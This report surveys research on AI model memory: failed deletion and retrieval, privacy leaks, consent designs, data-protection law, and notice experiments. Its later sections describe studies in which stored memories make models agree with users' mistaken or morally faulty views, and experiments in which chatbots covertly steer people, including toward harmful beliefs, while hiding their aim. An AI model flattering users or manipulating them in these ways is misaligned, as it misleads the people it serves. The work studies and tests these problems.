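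The low scores for edits suggest that correcting a fact is harder than changing one stored sentence, because other memories may mention the fact or follow from it. If the woman tells an assistant that she does not have kidney disease after all, the assistant should also delete any memory that she must avoid certain painkillers because of the disease. Otherwise, it will keep giving advice based on the old diagnosis.

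Goel and colleagues also tried setting a rule in advance, such as "Do not retain the user's health information." They tested this only on MilaMem, with a separate model checking each new memory against the rule. Without the check, MilaMem may have kept everything the rule prohibited. With it, at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts came back later, but MilaMem also lost about 15.5% of the facts it was allowed to keep. They recommend letting people view and delete individual memories themselves, without relying on the assistant. Claude's list of topics comes close to this, as does ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, if the list is complete.

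### Stored, shown and used

A complete list of stored memories would still not tell users which of them affect an answer. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, put the point as a product of two factors:

effect of a memory on an answer = chance that the software retrieves it × its effect once retrieved

If the software never retrieves a memory, the first factor is zero, and the memory makes no difference however important it is. To measure how often this happens, the researchers used collections of long conversations with questions that the assistant can answer only by recalling particular earlier remarks. In one collection, each question came with an average of 487 stored memories, and the software could put six of them into the model's input. It never retrieved 61 (54%) of the 113 memories that the questions required. In a second collection, it missed 67%. Mem0, which developers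 already use in products, missed 28%.

A consumer assistant may retrieve more than six memories at once or include a summary every time. But retrieving more memories helped only slowly. To reach half of the memories that Mem0 missed, the software would have had to retrieve 138 at once. Correctness scores stayed near 0.2 until the model had every memory it needed, then jumped to 0.73.

Behnam and Wang also found that, across 11,651 memories, Mem0 only added entries and never replaced any, so contradictory facts accumulated. A correction would therefore be stored alongside the old diagnosis, and the answer could depend on which one the software retrieved.

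Assistants can also use a memory where they shouldn't. In another part of *HEAMS*, the assistant had to write messages to other people, and its memory held both details suitable for the recipient and private ones. With HippoRAG 2, it wrote a helpful message in 94.8% of the tasks but revealed at least one private detail in 71.7%. With MilaMem, a filter that passed on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them reduced such leaks from 57.6% of tasks to 31.8%, while helpful messages fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. Goel and colleagues changed only what reached the model, not the stored information.

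ChatGPT's memory summary and list of sources don't help much when the software fails to retrieve something. If the woman does have kidney disease and the summary page lists it, she may assume that the assistant considered it when it told her ibuprofen was fine. The only clue that it didn't would be a missing note under the answer, and even that would be unreliable because the list of sources may be incomplete.

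## Should an assistant ask before it remembers?

Because deletion can fail, it matters whether an assistant saves a detail in the first place. It could ask first, but many users know too little about how its memory works to give a useful answer, and frequent questions would tire them. The case for asking is strongest for health and other sensitive subjects. For everything else, a sensible default probably protects more people than asking would.

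### Seven designs and what they demand of users

| Design | What the user must notice or understand | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off until the user turns it on | That the feature exists and what it would add | Turn it on once |
| Memory on, with an opt-out | That the assistant keeps details at all, preferably before mentioning anything private | Find the setting and turn it off |
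| Asking before storing each item | How the detail might matter in later chats | Answer every time |
| Asking before using an item | Why the detail matters to the present question | Answer when it comes up |
| Separate memories for work, health and so on | Which memory is active | Set them up and pick one for each chat |
| Expiry dates | How long the detail will stay true | Choose a period or accept the standard one |
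| Subjects the assistant never stores | Where the boundaries lie | Repeat those facts whenever they matter |

Products can combine these designs. Claude, for example, has memory on by default for personal accounts but leaves out sensitive subjects unless the user turns on a setting.

The timing of the assistant's question affects how easily the user can answer it. For example, a woman might mention her kidney disease and, months later, ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. If the assistant asks whether to store the diagnosis when she first mentions it, she has to foresee the later question about painkillers. If it waits until she asks about ibuprofen, the relevance is obvious, but the company has already held the diagnosis for months.

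Guo, He and Quan studied this second kind of question with users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), they distinguish between permission to keep a detail, permission to use it and permission to mention it. One of the eight people they interviewed about memory wanted the companion to ask before each use. Others cared more about being able to inspect and correct what it had stored. The researchers warn that the question can itself be an unwanted reminder, so it should not reveal the detail and should be easy to decline. They wrote instructions based on these ideas for five models. Two other models judged the replies and preferred those written with the instructions overall, but no users rated them.

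### What users think memory is

Asking people before remembering something is useful only if they know what they are agreeing to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that it ended with the chat, and one said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People who believe this may reveal more than they otherwise would and may assume that opening a new chat erases what they said.

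Others thought memory worked by training the model on their chats, and one worried about this use of his data. Training is separate and has its own setting, so turning off memory wouldn't address his worry. Another interviewee had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

Several of the interviewees listed GPT-3.5 among the models they used, so awareness may have improved since. But when Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, most were still unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They saw its memory as more detailed and less forgetful than a person's, and wanted it to be easier to see and control.

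OpenAI's memory documentation includes the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That claim is doubtful for users who don't know what the assistant has kept.

### Wanting control without wanting to be asked

Many of the people in Zhang's study wanted to decide what an assistant remembers. The researchers suggest holding each new memory as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. But not everyone who wants control wants to review each memory this way.

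In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. Seven welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining their needs again. For someone who types slowly, this is closer to an accessibility feature than a convenience, which is a reason not to have memory off by default. Yet when the interviewer proposed letting users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it, four of the eight who discussed the idea declined it.

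One of the four, who uses a power wheelchair, explained that nobody can predict when a detail will be relevant. This person had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it also reminds them to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. A yes-or-no question about storage wouldn't have prevented this, because the detail is sometimes useful. Another participant never notices when ChatGPT saves something, so wouldn't think to use the control.

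The wheelchair user keeps separate accounts for business, personal life and a hobby, because it is easier to tell an assistant something new than to separate what it has mixed up. Separate personas within one assistant worked less well. When the user asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected that the suggestion didn't fit a diet that belonged to another persona. Another participant thought managing separate memories would be overwhelming.

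Some people liked the idea of expiry dates, but they wanted very different periods. One disabled participant suggested a limit of a year, or forgetting a project once it was finished. One companion user said a week was enough for a passing mood. Two days after a low mood, another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" A single expiry date can't suit both a bad evening and a permanent disability. For the woman with the sore back, an assistant might reasonably remember the pain for a few weeks and the kidney disease for many years.

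Permission can also become outdated. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion apps said they told their companions more over time, partly because the companions remembered earlier conversations, though some were more careful with ChatGPT. Someone who agrees to memory on the first day may therefore be agreeing to store things they don't yet expect to share.

### Delete buttons and memory switches

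People seem to find it more reassuring to be able to undo a disclosure than to prevent its storage. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated four of nine security and privacy controls, imagining a chatbot with each one. They rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected it to be.

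The table compares six controls with a button for deleting a conversation. A figure of 0.40 means the odds of a higher rating were 0.40 times those for the delete button. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Chat that is not saved to the history | 0.71 | 0.62* | 0.81 |
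| Use without logging in | 0.46* | 0.38* | 0.29* |
| Memory switch | 0.40* | 0.32* | 0.93 |
| Opt-out from model training | 0.31* | 0.25* | 0.54* |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25* | 0.35* | 0.31* |

The memory switch scored much lower than deletion on willingness to use a chatbot and on protection, but about the same on helpfulness. Participants explained that memory lets a chatbot build on what it knows, but also gives it more information that could be used against them. The paper sometimes describes the lower-rated controls as reducing willingness, but these figures show only that willingness was lower with them than with deletion. A memory switch might still be better than no control.

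Deletion was also easier to understand. Some participants thought on-device processing was a speed feature or a way to continue a chat on another device. The ratings therefore partly measure how clearly a short description explains each control, and they are weak evidence of how well each control protects people.

That matters because 34% of participants doubted that such controls would work as promised. The audit by Jarin and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and Copilot still revealed personal details after deletion, suggests this doubt was justified. In addition, 33% said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more open. If they shared more because they trusted a delete button that worked badly, they could be more exposed than if they had no button.

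### Leaving some subjects out from the start

An assistant could instead exclude whole subjects without asking about each detail. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explores which subjects those might be, using 179 incidents collected from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. It sorts the information into 15 categories. Some, such as health and ethnic background, are familiar from privacy law. Others include loneliness, a poor self-image and conflicts with friends or colleagues.

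The team then built a prototype called FENCE, which protects all 15 categories unless the user deselects some. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it in that chat, but the whole conversation stays out of memory. By default, the conversation also disappears after 24 hours. A banner shows the category and lets the user keep the conversation or allow it into memory.

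Fifteen people tried both FENCE and an ordinary memory system, which let them remove information only after it had been stored. The median score for understanding what the system would remember rose from 3.5 with the ordinary system to 4.5 with FENCE, and trust rose from 3 to 4. Usability improved slightly, from 5.75 to 6.25. Mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

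With the ordinary system, only three of the 15 people found the memory page on their own, even though the researchers had told them to assume they did not want the information kept. Seven told the assistant to forget the information or stop retaining it, and two deleted the conversation.

The comparison probably favours FENCE somewhat. All the participants had previously wanted an AI to forget something. FENCE's set-up screens also explained how memory worked, which may account for some of the gain in understanding. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would tire of correcting FENCE's mistakes. It also didn't include a version that asked before storing each item.

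Some category labels would be missing or wrong and would need correcting. On a test of 1,300 messages, the model used in the prototype found 82% of the labels that most of the human annotators had chosen. The best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. If a false alarm excludes an entire conversation, one mislabeled remark could remove months of unrelated work from memory. Even a correct label may not match what the user wants. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

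Health is the hardest subject to exclude because it is often both sensitive and useful. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI described how ChatGPT used her earlier lab results to suggest a vaccination that a nurse had left out, and the nurse agreed it was a good idea. A rule against storing health information would have prevented the suggestion unless Wadsworth Kaplan had supplied the results again.

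### Asking or relying on good defaults

The main argument for asking is consent. Dash and colleagues recorded an example in which a user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it without asking. Most people would probably accept that but object if it saved a diagnosis the same way. Asking would also let users correct wrong inferences. The woman who wondered whether her back pain came from her kidneys could correct the assistant if it asked, "Shall I remember that you have kidney disease?"

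However, the moment when a user shares something can be a bad time to decide whether the assistant should remember it. Some people surveyed by Xu and colleagues had said more than they intended while upset, short of sleep or drunk. Zhang and colleagues add that giving users more choices can tire them and leave them feeling less in control.

How tiring the questions would be depends on how often the assistant asked. Dash and colleagues studied the histories of 80 people, in which ChatGPT had created about 1,970 memories without a request. Asking before each one would have meant an average of about 25 questions per person over their whole history, and many more for heavy users. If ChatGPT had asked only before saving memories about health, nearly two thirds of the participants would have seen no questions, based on the study's classification of the memories.

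Those figures come from the older system of separate saved memories. A synthesised profile changes in the background, so there is no such natural moment to ask the user. The assistant could collect proposed changes for the user to review, as in Zhang's "pending" design. But some people would never open the list, so the designer would still need a good default for whether unanswered items enter memory or expire.

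Defaults matter most if few people change them. This is hard to check for memory because the large AI companies do not appear to publish how many users turn it off or edit it. The indirect evidence is mixed. Of the people whom Kwesi and colleagues asked about deleting conversations, 46% said they had deleted emotionally sensitive chats, compared with 14% who had used an opt-out from model training. The study gives no such figure for memory switches. People may well use a familiar button beside a chat but leave a settings page untouched, as most FENCE participants did.

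This evidence supports storing ordinary preferences by default, leaving out sensitive details, and asking permission to store a sensitive detail when it would clearly help. Claude's setting for sensitive subjects comes close to this, but people have to know it exists. If the assistant asked the woman whether to remember her kidney disease just after the disease had changed its advice about ibuprofen, she would have a concrete reason to say yes or no.

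### What data protection law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data, to have mistakes corrected and, under certain conditions, to have the data erased. Companies normally have a month to respond. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so it can include both what the user typed and what the assistant concluded about them.

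The GDPR does not generally require an assistant to ask before it remembers that someone prefers short answers. Consent is one of several legal grounds a company can use, and fulfilling a contract is another. But for data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, a company needs explicit consent or a specific exception. The GDPR also requires companies to set their defaults to process only the data each purpose needs. How far that limits an always-on memory is debatable.

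California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to know what personal information a business holds about them, to correct it and to delete it. The act counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business makes itself. The right to delete covers only information collected from the person, so an inferred diagnosis might fall outside it. The person could still ask the business to correct the diagnosis.

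California mostly lets people limit certain uses of sensitive information after a company has collected it, whereas the GDPR more often requires permission first. California's list also includes precise location, account credentials and the contents of private messages. Neither law has a category for loneliness or a poor self-image, which people in the FENCE survey wanted assistants to forget.

### Regulating the memory page itself

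These rights are of little use to people who don't know that an assistant has stored anything. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating AI agents through their user interfaces. Based on an examination of 22 agents, it identifies six interface features that governments could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit. Laws already require some interface features, such as an unsubscribe button in marketing emails and certain privacy controls under the GDPR and CCPA.

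Under the proposal, users could add, change or delete memories, including characteristics that the agent had inferred. Regulators could also limit how many clicks it takes to reach the memory page, so that companies couldn't hide it. Many companies already have reasons to offer such features, because they make products easier to use. Feng and colleagues still want the law to require them, so that companies don't remove them out of convenience or market pressure. But they would start by requiring features that companies have less reason to provide, so memory pages might not come first.

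A rule about clicks wouldn't make the page complete, and the audit by Jarin and colleagues found large gaps in several such pages. Feng and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators check whether required features work as expected, and audits with invented users are one way to do that. They also want regulators to test how people respond to these features, in case they backfire. A compulsory question before every memory would need such a test, because people might learn to click "yes" just to get back to their chat.

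## Does memory make an assistant more flattering or more persuasive?

A memory can distort later answers even when the user has agreed to it. In most tests, models given a user's earlier opinions or profile agreed with that user more often when they should have objected. The increase ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the question and the form of the memory. There is less evidence that personal information makes an assistant more persuasive, and the largest study found only a small gain.

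### How a stored opinion reaches a factual answer

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Without memory, the model receives only the question, and a good model will answer that the wall is too narrow to see with the naked eye. If the assistant has memory and the user once mentioned learning at school that the wall is visible, a search for relevant memories will probably retrieve that remark because it is about the same subject. The remark is evidence only of what the user was taught, but once it is in the input, the model may answer that the wall is visible.

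The example comes from *MemSyco-Bench*, a set of tests by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Unlike in ordinary sycophancy, the question contains no opinion, and the user may have forgotten the remark, so they have little reason to suspect it shaped the answer.

Memory should sometimes change an answer. If the woman with the sore back has kidney disease, that should affect the advice she gets about ibuprofen. But a search for memories about painkillers could easily retrieve both her diagnosis and a stored record of her belief that ibuprofen is harmless, and that belief should not affect the advice.

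When Xiang and colleagues added misleading remarks to factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. With the remarks, it gave the suggested wrong answer 52.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% without them. The researchers then tested seven memory systems, which had to pick up such remarks from long conversations. On these factual questions, the same model scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems. It scored 61.7% when given the whole conversation instead.

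### What a memory leaves out

Part of the problem can arise when software turns a conversation into short notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called MIST from 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, they had models write a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a particular wrong answer. Five models then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

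The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context. The first row is not zero, presumably because a model's answers vary between attempts.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
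| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The large figures all come from the moral questions. On science and medicine, the notes roughly tripled the rate but left it below 4%. One possible reason is that a note about someone's moral views looks like a preference to respect, whereas a mistake about chemistry is recognizable as an error.

To find the cause, the team varied the notes and the instructions separately. With the same minimal instructions, models adopted the user's wrong answer on 27.7% of moral questions when they had the notes and 12.6% when they had the conversation. Instructions that presented the conversation as a set of memories also raised the rate, from 12.6% to 21.4%.

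The notes often left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell much further, to 6.9%, when the user accepted the assistant's correction during the conversation.

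This may explain why using the whole conversation was much safer than using the notes in MIST but not in *MemSyco-Bench*. Many of the misleading remarks in *MemSyco-Bench* are passing mentions of a habit or something familiar, so the original conversation may have contained no objection that could be lost in the notes.

Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's earlier view was right, the memory systems corrected 72% to 87% of wrong answers to moral questions and about 40% of wrong answers to science questions. A system that ignored users' opinions would lose these corrections.

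Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0. Warning the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation lowered it to 20.3%, although Mem0 then tended to attribute the assistant's corrections to the user in its notes. Replacing the notes with short summaries of both sides lowered it the most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved recall in a separate test. This method had no way to resolve contradictions as conversations accumulated, so it would probably get worse with long use.

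### Profiles that contain no relevant opinion

An assistant may become more agreeable even if its memory contains nothing about the subject being discussed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

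The models answered without context, with a student's chats, or with a memory profile distilled from those chats. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with chats | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
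| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of their effect. Long conversations that contained no information about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found a smaller effect across 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. The study counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by 7.0 points on average. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

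All 14 models became more agreeable when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had a weaker effect, adding only 3.9 points, when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated it from the message.

The assistant's role can reverse part of the effect of personalisation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including their age, education and personality. Another model compared each personalised answer with a generic one, so 50% means no difference.

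When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally supportive in 65.8% of comparisons. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%, so the models usually challenged that view more when they had the description. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. On factual questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

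Kelley and Riedl also used conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues. Personalisation made the models' tone more supportive but did not consistently change whom they blamed. The results may differ from Jain and colleagues' because Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the descriptions. If so, a company could reduce flattery by changing the model's instructions for using memories, without deleting any.

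### Stress tests and newer models

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for sycophancy, and half of them failed at least 97.8% of the cases. These rates don't show how often assistants flatter users in ordinary use, because the team searched for combinations of memories and questions that would trigger sycophancy. A model also failed a case if any one of its three answers was sycophantic. The results are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59.0% of the cases, while three models failed every one. Failures fell substantially when the team turned memory off.

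Newer models also do better in tests where they decide what to save. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two programs that let an AI agent keep its own notes. A user made a questionable claim in one chat, then asked related questions in the next without repeating it. The failure rate was the average of four measures of how far the later answers relied on the claim. With one of the programs, it fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol.

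Even the newest models in four families failed more often when they had saved the claim (40.8% of the time) than when they had not (16.8%). Some of this gap may exist because an agent is more likely to save a claim it already accepts. But the notes could also make a claim look better founded than it was. In 38.8% of all runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference.

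### Does personal information make an assistant more persuasive?

A sycophantic assistant shifts its answer towards the user's opinion, while a persuasive one brings the user closer to its own view. Memory could help an assistant persuade by revealing which arguments, examples or fears matter to a particular person.

The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also cites research in which GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with such information than without it.

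Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the opposite in a different setting. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. Participants made a decision and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but explained them to some participants in terms of their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it also added praise and emojis.

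The plain, impersonal assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailored explanations and a warm tone each made the assistant less persuasive, although using both together restored some of the effect. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed people's decisions. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. An assistant evidently doesn't need personal information about someone to change their mind, at least on an unfamiliar subject. However, this assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, and a real one could use such information more discreetly.

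Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much personalisation adds to persuasion on a much larger scale, in political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that personalisation helped, but only a little compared with larger models and further training. Models told to provide new information shifted people's opinions by 10.60 percentage points, 2.29 more than models given a basic instruction to persuade. If an assistant persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, its memory of the user may add little.

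Differences in study design explain some of the disagreement. Yazan and colleagues describe research by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy across three experiments. A fourth experiment included a group that received untailored answers, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that received personalised ones.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), messages tailored to people's demographics raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages tailored to the wrong demographics consistently raised less than either correctly tailored or generic ones. An assistant with a mistaken memory of a user might therefore be less persuasive than one with no memory.

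Most of these experiments gave the model a few facts about a person, such as their age, occupation or politics. A memory built up over months can contain much more. The ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined, for example, included fears and feelings of loneliness. Experiments with demographic data might therefore underestimate what an assistant with a long memory could do.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use of memory. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. One group's assistant remembered the earlier conversations, another's had their survey answers, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The type of personalisation did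 affect how receptive people were to advice and what they disclosed. However, the study lasted only five days, and the assistant was not trying to persuade anyone of a particular position.

### Which controls could help?

A chat without memory should remove the influence of stored opinions. *MemSyco-Bench* and MIST support this, because models matched the user's mistake less often when they had no memory. But both tested models, not the memory switches that companies offer. Turning memory off also leaves the model's ordinary sycophancy in place. When Jain and colleagues tested models without any context, 30% to 73% of the answers found no fault with the person asking.

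Mao and colleagues tested several ways of correcting a saved claim, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the results for one of the two agent programs when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim. The other program gave similar results.

| Correction after the first chat | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| User takes back the claim | 33.6% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
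| Agent treats all notes as unverified | 27.8% |

The rate was about 30% even when the agent had saved nothing, so removing a note could not have achieved much more. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as asking for a correction afterwards. But about three quarters of the saved claims remained after two requests to correct or delete the notes. The corrections may have worked by qualifying a claim without removing it. The experiment did not test a user deleting a note directly from a settings page. Outsiders can also plant false memories, which makes it more important to have a reliable way to inspect and delete them.

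When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?" in tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average performance fell by 9.9% to 27.7%, depending on the memory system. The model seemed to stick more closely to the memory instead of reconsidering it.

Mao and colleagues found that saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4% when the agent had saved the claim and 17.8% when it had not. Keeping a separate memory for each project should prevent some of these failures, but it would not stop a mistaken belief about a project from affecting later work on that project. A list of memory sources could alert the person asking about the Great Wall that the answer drew on something they had said themselves. They would still have to notice it, recognise the problem and ask again without that memory. None of these studies tested either control.

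Developers could also make the software more selective about which memories it retrieves, but this can remove useful ones. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a strict filter reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Similarly, if the woman with the sore back turned memory off for that chat, her old belief that ibuprofen is harmless wouldn't affect the answer, but the answer would also leave out her kidney disease unless she mentioned it in her question.

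## Do disclosures protect people from manipulation?

Memory controls show some of the information an assistant has about a user, but not the assistant's aim, which a disclosure can reveal. In two experiments from 2026, people moved much less towards a chatbot's position once they knew its aim and methods. Learning only that the chatbot was an AI made no difference, and warnings about flattery and "Sponsored" labels didn't clearly change what people concluded or chose. The notices that worked depended on researchers who knew what the chatbot was doing and had no reason to hide it.

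### An AI label or a statement of purpose

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They told the model to win support for the policy with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat began. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds and said they would be talking to "an AI chatbot, not a person". During the chat, a banner read "you are chatting with an AI chatbot". The third group's card added "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also said that the chatbot had been instructed not to admit this, quoted part of those instructions, and said that the chatbot would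 use facts and expert opinions. This group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and statement of purpose | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, and the data rule out one larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation is that people learned nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI.

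The statement of purpose halved the shift, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw it found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, but they were not noticeably angrier. They didn't end the chat early either, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more than people who had seen no notice.

People whose opinions shift less don't necessarily make better decisions. The chatbot argued mainly from evidence, and someone who discounts all of it will resist the true claims along with the false ones. The experiment didn't measure whether people ended up better informed. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive, so the effect might be smaller on subjects where people are harder to persuade.

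### Persuasion knowledge

The result fits the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people learn over the years how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they treat the message as coming from someone who wants something from them, rather than as neutral advice, and look harder for weaknesses in it.

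A notice can help people recognize a persuasion attempt, but only if it gives them information they haven't already worked out. Labeling an obvious advertisement "advertisement" should therefore do little, and the AI label was much like that. The statement of purpose, by contrast, raised people's awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale.

The survey introduced every chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no notice could have guessed the chatbot's aim. Perhaps many of them didn't, and the card put people on guard by revealing that aim. Or perhaps it put them on guard by describing the chatbot's method, or by revealing that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. The card disclosed all of this at once, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured arguing back after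 they measured opinions, so they can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

### Pointing out the tactics during the chat

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed notice that appeared during the manipulation. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to push them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

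About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the DISARM screen warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social), and tags appeared under earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, users could open any tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might influence them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

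People's agreement with the harmful belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM. DISARM also sharply lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. Their intention to act on its advice fell less, from 4.24 to 3.23 out of 7, so some people evidently still planned to follow advice from a chatbot they no longer trusted.

At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's hidden aim. Among people who had used the ordinary chat, the intention to act on the advice then fell to 3.63, still higher than in the DISARM group before the announcement. Learning about manipulation during the chat seems to reduce its effect more than learning about it afterwards, although the DISARM group had also received much fuller explanations.

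People who used DISARM were better protected, but they also became less inclined to believe that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind (4.61 before the study, 4.18 after it). The other group's view hardly changed. DISARM users may reject good advice if they become suspicious of honest assistants too.

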